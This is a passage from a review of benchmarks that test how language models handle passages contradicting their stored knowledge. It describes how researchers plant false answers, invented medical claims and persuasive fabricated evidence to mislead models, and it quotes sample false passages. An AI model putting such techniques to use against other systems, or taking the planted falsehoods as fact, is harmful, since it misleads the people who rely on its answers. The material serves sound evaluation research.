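The closed-book filter is also limited, because choosing questions that one model fails with one prompt doesn't guarantee that another model, or the same model with another prompt, needs the passage. For the enriched Natural Questions cases, Yu and colleagues selected seed questions that ChatGPT had failed closed-book, using a prompt without worked examples. When they later asked the questions closed-book with five examples in the prompt, ChatGPT answered about 22% correctly. GPT-4, which wasn't used in the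 selection, answered about 36% correctly.

The enriched cases still provide evidence that GPT-4 used the passages. With the same five examples and the passages expanded by searching for the question, it answered 80.7% correctly. Even if it recalled every answer it had got right closed-book, it must have needed the passage for at least 45% of the cases. Readers can make this calculation if the tester reports the closed-book score next to the open-book one.

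### How many answers it takes to establish knowledge

A single closed-book answer can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. The question about Baga Beach offers two choices, North Goa and South Goa, so a model that knows nothing about the beach will guess right half the time. After a correct guess, the tester would wrongly record a knowledge conflict.

A single answer can also fail to show what a model knows. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with no documents. When a model answered wrongly, they tried equivalent rewordings and changes to the instructions that added no hints. With ten such variations, about 62% of the wrongly answered questions got a correct answer at least once. But for a typical question of this kind, only 13% of the rewordings worked for Llama and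 17% for Gemma. Some of the successes may also have been guesses, since one correct answer was enough. So a wrong answer without documents is decent evidence that a model can't recall the answer reliably, but poor evidence that it never learned it.

Repeating a question helps, but the number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to rule out. *FAITH* (2026) uses six answers. A model with an even chance of being right would get all six wrong only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶), so six failures make it unlikely that the model knows the answer well. They do much less to rule out weak knowledge, because a model that is right 15% of the time, about the rate that Kim and colleagues found, would get all six wrong 38% of the time.

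The 80% rule that Luo and colleagues used is stricter. For each question *q*, it requires:

$$\min_{m}\, \hat{a}_{q,m} \geq 0.8$$

Here *â* is the share of correct answers that model *m* gives without a document, and the minimum is taken over all the models in the study. On older test sets, each model gave five answers per question, so the rule required four to be correct.

Requiring at least four correct answers out of five makes it much harder to pass by luck. On a two-option question, a model that guesses at random passes 19% of the time, compared with 50% if it answers only once. If five models guessed independently, all of them would pass on about one question in 4,000. But real models don't guess independently. A model that leans towards one option will keep choosing it, and repeating the question isn't enough to distinguish this habit from knowledge. Five answers are also a small sample,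 so a model that is right 60% of the time would still pass in about a third of attempts.

The 80% threshold is a convention. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) also treats knowledge as mastered at about 80% accuracy, with a tolerance of ten points. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) require 85% accuracy over 32 answers to call a fact "highly known".

### Filtering questions or sorting them

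A strict filter makes failures easier to interpret but narrows the test. If every model must already know the answer to every question, each weak model added to the study shrinks the set, and the remaining questions are mostly common knowledge. Yu and colleagues object to restricting a test to questions that models can answer closed-book, because the resulting set is smaller and simpler than what people ask in practice. Their objection is fair for a test of reading, but a test of whether models give up correct beliefs needs the restriction because the models must hold those beliefs at the start.

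Some testers apply one filter and then use the same questions for every model. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) filtered two trivia sets for strong stored knowledge and gave the same 8,000 questions from each to models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Identical questions make the scores easy to compare, but the smallest and largest models are unlikely to know all the same facts, so some cases will conflict with one model's stored knowledge and not another's.

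Testers can avoid both problems by keeping all the questions and reporting results by how well each model knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues sort questions into four tiers: highly known (at least 85% of closed-book answers correct), maybe known (30% to 85%), weakly known (above zero but below 30%) and unknown (none correct). They then change a year in the passage by 20 to 200 years. For example, they change the date of a census in Lukhi, an Iranian village, from 2006 to 1966 or 2106. On highly known facts, the models quickly stopped following the passage as the false year moved further from the true one. On weakly known and unknown facts, they still followed it more than 70% of the time at the largest changes.

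The choice of questions can therefore greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model adopts the planted answer 20% of the time when it knows the fact well and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If four fifths of the facts in a test were well known to the model, the adoption rate would be 32%. If only one fifth were, the rate would be 68%, even though the model behaves the same way in both tests.

### How questions go stale

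Models' stored knowledge also changes from one generation to the next. ConflictQA, an older dataset of knowledge conflicts, includes a "memory answer" that GPT-4 gave to each question. Luo and colleagues warn that newer models may answer differently, in which case a passage meant to conflict with a model's memory may not contradict it, and may even agree with it. They therefore rechecked every question with the five models in their study.

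News questions also become outdated because an event that happens after one model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) falls before a later model's cutoff. ChatGPT couldn't answer ReEval's enriched RealtimeQA cases closed-book, but the training data of a 2026 model probably covers many of the events, so that model could pass by recalling them.

FutureBench, which Lai and Huang released in November 2026, is designed to be updated. It takes its questions from TiEBe, a growing collection of questions about dated events, and divides them into two cohorts. The pre-cutoff cohort has 1,827 items from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on it. The post-cutoff cohort has 1,802 items from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

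The dates only suggest what a model has learned, so Lai and Huang also have each model answer every question without a passage, with the option to abstain. They class an item as "known" to that model if its answer is correct and "unknown" otherwise. This check matters even for events before the cutoff. Of the 1,825 such items with complete results, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 749.

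Differences this large distort comparisons between models. Under the main prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of the pre-cutoff items and DeepSeek-V3 on 79.9%. GPT-5.1's rate was 33.1% on items it knew and 76.4% on the rest. If it had known as few of the items as DeepSeek-V3 did and behaved the same way within each group, its overall rate would have been about 59%. By this estimate, over 40% of the gap between the two models reflects how much they know, and the rest reflects how they treat passages. The estimate is approximate because the two models' unknown items aren't the same questions.

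When new models appear, Lai and Huang recommend two comparisons. The first reruns the old cohort of questions with the same passages, which shows how models differ on identical inputs. The second uses a new cohort built from recent events, with the same kinds of passages. Testers should repeat the no-passage check for every model on both cohorts. They should report the results separately because the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, and a combined score would mix that difference with changes in the models.

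The procedure also requires records of the questions, passages, prompts, replies and exact model versions. Lai and Huang did not keep fixed versions of the models they tested or record the original access dates, so later testers can't be sure they are using the same models. Some models also become unavailable. For example, Lai and Huang could not access Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they ran the pre-cutoff tests, and Yu and colleagues lost access to Claude 2 before they finished theirs.

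Another weakness is that each known or unknown label rests on a single answer. Lai and Huang accepted this to keep the number of queries low enough that the check could be repeated. Asking the identical question again would add little, because they ran the models at temperature 0, which makes replies nearly the same each time. Rewording the question would be more useful, but Kim and colleagues found that their labels settled after about ten paraphrases, which would require about ten times as many queries.

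On the newer events, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions correctly without a passage. Some of the correct answers involved older facts. One question from an April 2026 entry asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asks how long Boko Haram's insurgency had lasted, which a model can work out from the year it began.

Because the models can correctly answer so few of the post-cutoff questions on their own, this cohort tests how they handle new information more than how they handle conflicting information. The five models tested on both cohorts adopted 80.5% to 94.1% of the planted answers about newer events, compared with 33.9% to 82.1% for older ones. FutureBench counts each adoption as a failure, but a model with no information about an event usually cannot tell a false passage from a true one. A retrieval system also needs its model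 to accept plausible reports about something new when those reports are correct.

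## Replacing the answer in the evidence

To swap an answer, a tester needs a passage that supports a new one. The simplest method replaces the old answer wherever it appears and changes nothing else. A language model can also rewrite the passage to fit the new answer, or write an entirely new one. The choice of method seems to affect the results a great deal. Models often repeated their old answers in early tests that replaced single names, but they nearly always gave the new answers in a later test that used newly written passages.

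### Replacing a name

Longpre and colleagues set out the simplest method formally. A test case consists of a question *q*, an answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. Substitution turns it into a new case:

$$(q, a, c) \rightarrow (q, a', c')$$

The new answer is *a′*, and *c′* is the passage with every occurrence of *a* replaced by *a′*. The question stays the same. A name-recognition program finds the answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and links them to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The method discards questions with any other kind of answer.

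The new answer can come from four places. The examples below all replace "Saint Peter" in a passage about who guards the gates of heaven.

| Substitution | Source of the new answer | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | Whether a harmless change upsets the model |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant | Whether the model follows a changed fact |
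| Type swap | An answer of a different type | The United Nations | Whether the model balks at nonsense |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entry of the same type, chosen by its Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | Whether the fame of the new answer matters |

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models to answer questions from one retrieved passage, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly, with the answer in the passage replaced. With corpus substitution, a model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the planted answer more than half the time, and it repeated the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, repeated the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

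The model mostly kept its old answer when that answer had appeared in its training data. For the Natural Questions model, the memorisation ratio (the old answer's share of all old and planted answers) was 29.5% on questions it had trained on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On the first two groups, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

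The other substitutions show that wrong answers don't always come from memory. Replacing the answer with an alias didn't change the passage's meaning, yet the model gave neither name at least 15% of the time. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy words from the passage. It almost never gave the old answer, which was no longer in the passage, but it copied the wrong words in at least 15% of the cases it had previously got right. When the substitute was a different type of answer, the T5 model kept the old answer most often if a name had replaced a number or date. It did so at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, which is arguably sensible when the passage gives a person's name as a date.

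Training on substituted passages made the model much less likely to answer from memory. Longpre and colleagues added altered copies of the training passages that contained an answer, enlarging the training set by about a quarter. The memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose where memory was of little use, from 32.9% to 40.0% on Natural Questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA. On the training questions, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, as expected when a model relies less on memory.

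### Rewriting the passage with a language model

Replacing a name mechanically can leave pronouns or nicknames that match the old answer, and it works only when a program recognises the answer as a name, date or number. Yu and colleagues instead use ChatGPT to make the replacement in two steps.

In the Athens case, the first prompt contains the question, the correct answer ("the late 6th century BCE") and a request for a wrong answer that is short and of the same type. ChatGPT returns "the early 4th century BCE". The second prompt contains the passage, both dates and an instruction to replace the old date with the new one throughout. ChatGPT is allowed to adjust nearby words so that the sentences still fit together, but should leave most of the passage unchanged.

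The results below show how often models from 2023 gave the planted answer when the prompt contained no worked examples. An entailment model graded the replies. The normalised columns include only the cases each model answered correctly before the swap.

| Model | Natural Questions | Normalised | RealtimeQA | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 56.7% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 79.7% |
| ChatGPT | 77.3% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
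| PaLM | 74.7% | 80.1% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.3% | 84.7% | 88.6% | 90.9% |

GPT-4, the most capable model, followed the passages best. This looks like the reverse of the T5 result, perhaps because these four models differed in training as well as size, while the T5 models differed only in size. Three of the four did better on RealtimeQA, probably because its news questions were less familiar, so fewer of the swaps contradicted anything the models remembered.

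Rewriting did not always remove the support for the old answer. For a question about who brought the idea of castles to England, ChatGPT replaced the old answer with "British rulers", but the passage still described how William the Conqueror fortified the country and established 36 castles. GPT-4 answered "William the Conqueror", which counted as an error. In another case, the passage names the baby elephant in *The Jungle Book* as Dumbo, son of Hathi, and GPT-4 answered "Hathi". It may have remembered the original character or misread the sentence.

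The answer's position in the passage made little difference to most models. Alpaca was the exception, scoring 63.7% when the planted answer was in the first third of the passage and 50.6% when it was in the last, in a version of the test with worked examples. For a small model like Alpaca, some failures on swapped passages are probably ordinary reading failures.

### Writing a new passage

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, discard the original passage. They first ask the target model a question closed-book and have it write the background supporting its answer. Asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, a model might answer "Demis Hassabis" and describe how he founded the company. They then pick a conflicting answer, such as "Jeff Dean", and instruct ChatGPT to make up realistic evidence for it. A passage made up for another question states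 that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, that the French government's website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there.

Xie and colleagues then use an entailment model to confirm that each passage supports its answer. They also show the target model its own background text and drop the question if its answer changes, since the original answer can't have been firm. The answer changed in 2.3% to 16.6% of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. In the final test, the model chooses between its original answer, the conflicting answer and "uncertain".

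They also tried name substitution on PopQA, replacing the answer in the model's own background text. One altered passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". When asked for the capital, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", although the prompt included a clear instruction to use the passage. Given passages like this, the models tended to keep their old answers, especially the three commercial ones.

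When given newly written passages, the models mostly gave up their memorised answers. With two passages in the prompt that both supported the conflicting answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. For five open models it was between 1.7% and 4.6%. The ratio varied more on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

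Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its old answer despite a newly written passage that contradicted it. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the question gave the answer away, or the claim contradicted common sense. Two claims of this last kind, which a model could reasonably reject, were that snow is black and that EuroBasket 1953, a basketball tournament, had included a cycling competition.

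### Does coherence explain the difference?

Xie and colleagues think the models accepted the new passages because those passages were coherent. The London passage partly contradicts itself, because the monument and the country it mentions still point to Washington. A passage written from scratch has no details left over from an earlier version.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The substituted text was originally the model's own argument for its old answer, so it was full of details the model associates with that answer. The new text removes those details and adds invented evidence for the new answer. Either change could have caused the difference in results. The comparison also can't explain the T5 results, because those models differ from chat models in how they learned to use passages.

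Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that a T5-based system relied less on memorised answers when it was trained with more passages per question. They repeated the name substitution with this system, Fusion-in-Decoder, which can read many passages together, and replaced the answer in every passage it received. On Natural Questions, its memorisation ratio was 14.1% when it was trained with one retrieved passage per question and 3.6% when it was trained with 100. On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8% to 8.5%.

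The number of passages in training seems to matter because search results are unreliable. A single retrieved passage contained the answer to a Natural Questions item only 48.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a set of 100. A model trained with one passage per question therefore often has to produce an answer that isn't in the passage, so it learns to rely on memory. A model trained with 100 can nearly always copy the answer. The number of passages in the test mattered much less. The system trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when it was tested with one. Longpre and colleagues had found that their own models also memorised more when they trained on worse search results.

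So models can follow clumsy substitutions if their training taught them to rely on passages. But a model can have a low ratio and still read poorly. The system trained and tested with 100 passages gave the old answer in 2.4% of cases and the planted answer in 64.5%. About a third of its replies matched neither.

*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coherence is enough on its own by shortening the evidence to a single sentence, which leaves no room for contradictory details. If a model had answered that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, the evidence stated that it had 15. As in Xie's test, the model could choose its old answer, the new one or "uncertain".

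On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept its old answer in 50.0% of cases and took the new one in 48.0%. On PopQA, where Li and colleagues reused the conflicting answers Xie and colleagues had prepared, it kept the old answer in only 13.3%. That is close to the 8.9% Xie and colleagues found with two full passages, even though a single sentence contains much less evidence. The choice of questions therefore mattered more than whether the evidence was full passages or a single sentence.

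Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two question sets to memory strength, which they measure by asking each question in seven different wordings:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k \log p_k$$

The seven answers fall into *m* groups of matching answers, and *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If all seven agree, the score is 0, the highest possible. If one disagrees, the score is about −0.41, and if all seven differ, it is about −1.95. The study's "high" group runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which the model gave the same answer every time, whether or not that answer was correct.

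For all six models, the share of old answers rose with memory strength on both question sets. But memory strength doesn't explain the differences between models. Claude 3.5 had strong memories but kept its old answer on 2.0% of Natural Questions items, because it often chose "uncertain" (41.6%). LLaMA3.2-3B had the weakest memories and kept its old answer on 26.4%. How developers train a model to handle conflicts probably matters as much as what it has memorized.

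Li and colleagues then made the evidence longer in different ways. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the share of old answers changed as follows:

| Evidence | Old answer kept |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases of the claim | 11.3% |
| Three sentences that add supporting details | 39.9% |

The last row comes from a slightly smaller set of questions, on which a single sentence gave 48.8%. Adding details helped a little, but much less than restating the claim. Plain repetition had less effect or none in some other models, including ChatGPT, but paraphrasing generally worked.

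This suggests another reason the invented passages were so persuasive. The one about Néma asserts in three ways that the city is the capital. Xie and colleagues also have direct evidence that a bare assertion is weak. They gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its original answer and one supporting a conflicting answer, and it chose the conflicting answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the conflicting passage down to the answer alone, this fell to 18.8%.

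Coherence is only part of the explanation. Leftover details can make a model return to its old answer, but a model may also keep that answer after reading a coherent sentence, and one with suitable training will follow an incoherent passage. A low adoption rate on a swapped test could reflect leftover clues, a weakly stated claim, a strong memory of the old answer or the model's training. To separate these causes, a tester can run the same questions with a substituted passage and a newly written one, and report the results by how strongly the model remembers the old answer.

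### How far the new answer is from the old one

ClashEval varies how far the replacement is from the original answer, unlike all of these tests, which treat a swap as present or absent. Wu and colleagues collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, each with a document. They multiplied numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they wrote a slight change ("Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene"), a significant one ("Bilgorn Grevalle") and a comical one ("Blob Lawnface").

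They ran the test on six models of 2024. When a model had answered correctly without a document and then saw a false one, it gave the false answer in the following share of cases:

| Model | False answer adopted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% |

The study's often-quoted figure of "over 60%" thus applies only to the two GPT models. When Claude Opus's own answer was wrong and the document was right, it followed the document 90.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did, so its lower rate did not come from ignoring documents.

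The larger the change, the less often the models adopted it. GPT-4o accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of Sandy Gumulya, a tennis player's doubles partner, but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". The trend has exceptions. The original document on olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, gives a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, while GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o accepted an altered dose of 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

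This pattern helps catch absurd errors but offers little protection against realistic ones. A dose that is one and a half times too high is dangerous because it looks normal. The pattern also lets testers raise or lower the adoption rate by changing the size of the swaps, so a rate is hard to interpret unless that size is known.

The distance between an altered answer and the reference answer is only meaningful if the reference is correct, and ClashEval contains at least one reference answer that is wrong. It gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres per hour. GPT-4o accepted an altered time ten times as long, about eight minutes. ClashEval's scoring counts this as a gross error, though it is much closer to a possible time.

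Errors on altered tables can also be hard to interpret, as the Olympic questions show. Wu and colleagues took the records for these questions from Wikipedia tables, and even with the correct document, Llama-3 answered only 52.4% correctly, compared with over 90% for names, places, dates and news. If such a model gives a wrong answer after a tester overwrites one cell, it may have read the wrong row. GPT-4o scored 92.1% with the correct records, so its errors on altered ones are easier to interpret. Testers who alter tables should therefore report accuracy on the unaltered tables separately from accuracy on ordinary text.

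Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their original answer. For models whose word probabilities were available, Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer given without a document. They then compared confidence with how often the model followed the document, and found slopes from −0.1 to −0.45 across subjects. At the steepest slope, a model that is 90% confident follows the document 18 percentage points less often than one that is 50% confident. The effect was strong for dates and weak for news, where the models could answer few of the questions without a document.

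Wu and colleagues used this finding to make a simple correction. It converts the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document to percentiles, then keeps the answer with the higher percentile. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But the model also kept its own wrong answer more often when the document was right, and the rate of this error, called prior bias, rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The correction may not be worthwhile in ordinary use, because ClashEval contains far more false documents than a normal search would return.

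Zhou and colleagues reran part of ClashEval on later models and compared each with an ideal system that uses correct passages and answers from the model's memory when the passage is false. With false passages, GPT-4o scored 42.3% and the ideal system 50.0%, so GPT-4o lost few of the answers it knew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was similar (43.0% against 47.7%). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 16.3% against 48.0%. Even absurd changes often misled weak models. GPT-3.5 gave the right year in 1.7% of cases when the passage was off by 20 years, and in only 15.0% when it was off by 200.

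### Persuasive evidence and newer models

Two studies from 2026 test newer models with false claims that a language model made as convincing as it could. Neither study edits an existing passage.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, started from real news articles and had GPT-4.1 write false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradict known facts, while hard ones stay close to the article but distort its logic or leave out something important. GPT-4.1 then played three roles: a planner that drafted evidence for the claim, a reviewer that looked for conflicts with widely known facts, and a refiner that rewrote the evidence to remove them. The resulting 4,800 cases cover eight subjects. Seven models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

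GPT-5's average ratings show how much the quality of the evidence matters:

| Evidence shown with the claim | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Evidence from an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| New method, one round | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| New method, three rounds | 2.86 | 3.91 |

The earlier method's evidence hardly affected GPT-5 and made the hard claims slightly less believable. The new evidence roughly doubled the ratings, with an average increase of 93.0% across all models. Most of GPT-5's increase occurred after one round, so repeated polishing accounts for only a small part of it. Much of the rest presumably comes from how the planner and reviewer initially set up the evidence.

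These results fit the idea that evidence persuades a model when it agrees with the rest of the model's knowledge. They are weaker proof that the model accepts evidence too readily. A hard claim is a small distortion of a recent news story, and a model that has never seen the story can't easily check it. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and raising a rating in response to credible evidence is often reasonable. Testing whether a model raises its ratings too readily requires giving it true claims with evidence of the same quality. Still, in 29% of cases, the higher ratings led the models to replace cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice, such as acting immediately.

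Medicine offers a cleaner test because the questions have settled answers that the models can often give. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a resistance test that uses 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical and expert-level question sets. For each wrong option, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sentence supporting it with a false claim, such as an invented threshold or an exception to a treatment rule. The sentence took the form of a plain statement, a patient's belief, or a quotation from an authority such as a clinical guideline. The model being tested then received the question with one of these sentences and had to choose an option.

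The test covered 11 configurations of recent models, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. Adding the false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 45.4% changed to the option that the sentence supported and 6.1% changed to another wrong answer, for a total of 51.5%. Most of these errors therefore came from adopting the false claim, not from general confusion.

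A single sentence thus changed about half of the correct answers, without any of the detail in Xie's passages. Its apparent source made a large difference. Sentences attributed to an authority succeeded in 69.5% of cases. Invented exceptions, in which the general rule stands but supposedly doesn't apply to this patient, succeeded in 64.1%. A model may have little in memory that contradicts an exception, even if it has learned the rule well.

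Greater medical knowledge did not keep the models from abandoning correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning had the best accuracy on the original questions, 83.5%, and GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored 81.3%, so an ordinary medical exam would have rated them nearly equal. But Gemini abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1%.

Some of the recorded failures may not be real. Clinicians and medical researchers reviewed a sample of the questions, and in about one review in six they did not judge the original answer clearly correct given the false sentence. The study also counted a model as knowing an answer if it chose correctly once, which could have been a guess. Guessing probably inflates the failure rate most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the models abandoned 74.9% of their correct answers. On the MedQA questions, which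 resemble licensing exams, they abandoned 46.4%, which is still too many for lucky guesses to explain most of them.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues also showed the models a sentence for every option, including a true one for the correct answer. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The true sentence helped with some questions the models had got wrong before, but 18.7% of their correct answers became wrong. That share was below 10% for the stronger commercial models and 52.0% for the worst of the open and medical models.

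## Hiding, removing or contradicting the answer

Testers can also alter a passage without planting a false answer for the model to adopt. They can add related text around the answer to make it harder to find, or remove the answer, in which case the model should abstain. They can supply two passages that disagree, in which case the model should report the conflict. Each test requires a different ability, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

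| Change to the evidence | Correct response | Ability tested | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related text surrounds the answer | The original answer | Finding the answer | Answering from the added text |
| The answer is missing | Abstain | Recognising absence | Answering from memory or from a near match |
| Two passages give different answers | Report the conflict | Noticing disagreement | Giving one answer as if nothing contradicted it |

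### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang used SQuAD to build the best-known early test of whether programs can find the answer in a passage. In 2017 the best program scored 84.7% on SQuAD, measured by token overlap with the correct answers, not far below the human score of 91.2%. Jia and Liang doubted that such programs understood what they read, so they added a sentence to the end of each passage. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else, so the right answer stayed the same.

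In one case, the question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer as John Elway. The added sentence says that quarterback Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program called BiDAF answered correctly without the added sentence but answered "Jeff Dean" with it. Across sixteen published programs, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. A second version of the attack added arbitrary English words instead of a grammatical sentence, and the four programs tested on it averaged 7%.

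Jia and Liang call this weakness "overstability", in contrast to the oversensitivity of image classifiers. A reading program is overstable if it can't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Few sentences in ordinary passages resemble the question, so word overlap is usually enough to find the answer, and a program can score well on SQuAD without learning the difference.

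Training a model to withstand small disturbances in its input did little to help it withstand distractors. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT on inputs with small disturbances calculated from the model's gradients. The resulting model scored best on the distractor passages, but mainly because it was also better on ordinary ones. If a program is instead trained on distractors that people have written, it may learn to recognise them without getting better at comprehension. For example, if the extra sentence always comes last, a program can pass by ignoring the last sentence. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a later version, AddSent-Diverse, that varies the added sentences to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

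### Context enriching

ReEval's context enriching surrounds the answer with a whole passage of related material instead of a single sentence. It has four steps:

1. ChatGPT picks out the sentence in the original passage that supports the answer.
2. A search program looks for related Wikipedia passages, once with the question as its query and once with the original passage. Each time it keeps the top three, all from different Wikipedia pages.
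3. ChatGPT condenses each set of three passages into one.
4. ChatGPT merges each condensed passage with the supporting sentence, under an instruction to keep the answer in the text.

Each question therefore has two enriched versions, one expanded by question and one by evidence. The added text is about the same subject as the answer, so a model can't filter it out as irrelevant. The scores below are for 2023 models with no worked examples in the prompt, and the answers were graded by entailment.

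| Model | Natural Questions | RealtimeQA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 42.8% | 71.5% |
| Claude 2 | 43.5% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| PaLM | 66.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 68.4% | 78.4% |

These scores look much worse than they would under ordinary grading, because Yu and colleagues count a question as correct only if the model answers both enriched versions correctly. A model that got each version right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would score only 64%. For prompts with five worked examples, they also report the two versions separately. The table compares these results with the same models' scores on swapped passages, all from Natural Questions:

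| Model | Swapped passage | Enriched by question | Enriched by evidence | Both enriched versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| ChatGPT | 65.3% | 67.9% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 71.7% | 74.0% | 57.3% |
| PaLM | 78.4% | 73.5% | 78.1% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 73.0% |

Enriching and answer swapping are about equally hard for the model when each passage is scored separately. The combined scores make enriching look much harder because an enriched case requires the model to get more than one passage right, while a swapped case has only one. The comparison is rough because the enriched set leaves out questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory.

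Unlike the separate scores, the stricter rule reveals when a model answered only one of the two versions correctly. GPT-4 did so for about 18% of the questions, and ChatGPT for about a third. Both versions had the same question and supporting sentence, so the difference came from the surrounding text or from chance variation in the replies.

Competing answers in the added text are another explanation for some of the recorded errors. For a question about how long a Canadian prime minister stays in office, the reference answer is until he or she resigns, is dismissed or dies, but the enriched passage also mentions a term of "usually around 5 years", and GPT-4 gave that answer. Another passage gives the share of the Earth's surface covered by oceans as roughly 78% in its first sentence and more than 70% in its last. GPT-4 answered 70%, which is closer to the true figure of about 71%, but the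 reference answer is 78%. After the edit, these questions tested how GPT-4 handled conflicting information rather than whether it could find the answer, and the prompt had no instruction for reporting a conflict.

### Passages without the answer

A model that always gives its best guess can do well on enriched passages, since each contains an answer. To detect this guessing, testers need passages without an answer. SQuAD 2.0, an early test of this kind, added new unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. Because its answerable and unanswerable cases use different questions, a model might tell them apart by the questions alone. More recent tests keep the question and remove the answer from the passage.

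*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) used about 2,400 questions from ten existing question sets, with passages that GPT-4o had rewritten so that they no longer supported the answer but still read naturally. One passage compares how many people in Dallas carpooled and took public transport in 2015, while the question asks about 2009. A second model and then three human annotators checked each passage. The tested models were prompted to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it didn't contain the information.

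When the answer was missing, all 18 models did worse than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered "unknown" in 62.1% of cases. Accuracy on the original passages was a poor guide to how often a model would do this. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 75.8% on those passages but answered "unknown" only 7.4% of the time when the answer was missing.

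Phi-3-medium scored low partly because of how it worded its replies. When Ming and colleagues accepted other phrases, such as "no information", its score rose to 25.3%. But the accepted phrases also include the bare word "not", which could appear in a reply that answers the question. The stronger models' scores changed by two points at most, so the problem mainly affects comparisons among weaker models.

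Scores also varied greatly by question set. GPT-4o abstained correctly on 81.2% of the HotpotQA items but on only 18.0% of those from SearchQA, a set of quiz-show clues paired with search results. The clues are probably easy to answer from memory, and a model that can do so may give the answer despite the instruction to use only the passage. A low score on such questions therefore shows a failure to follow the instruction, which isn't necessarily a failure to detect that the passage lacks the answer.

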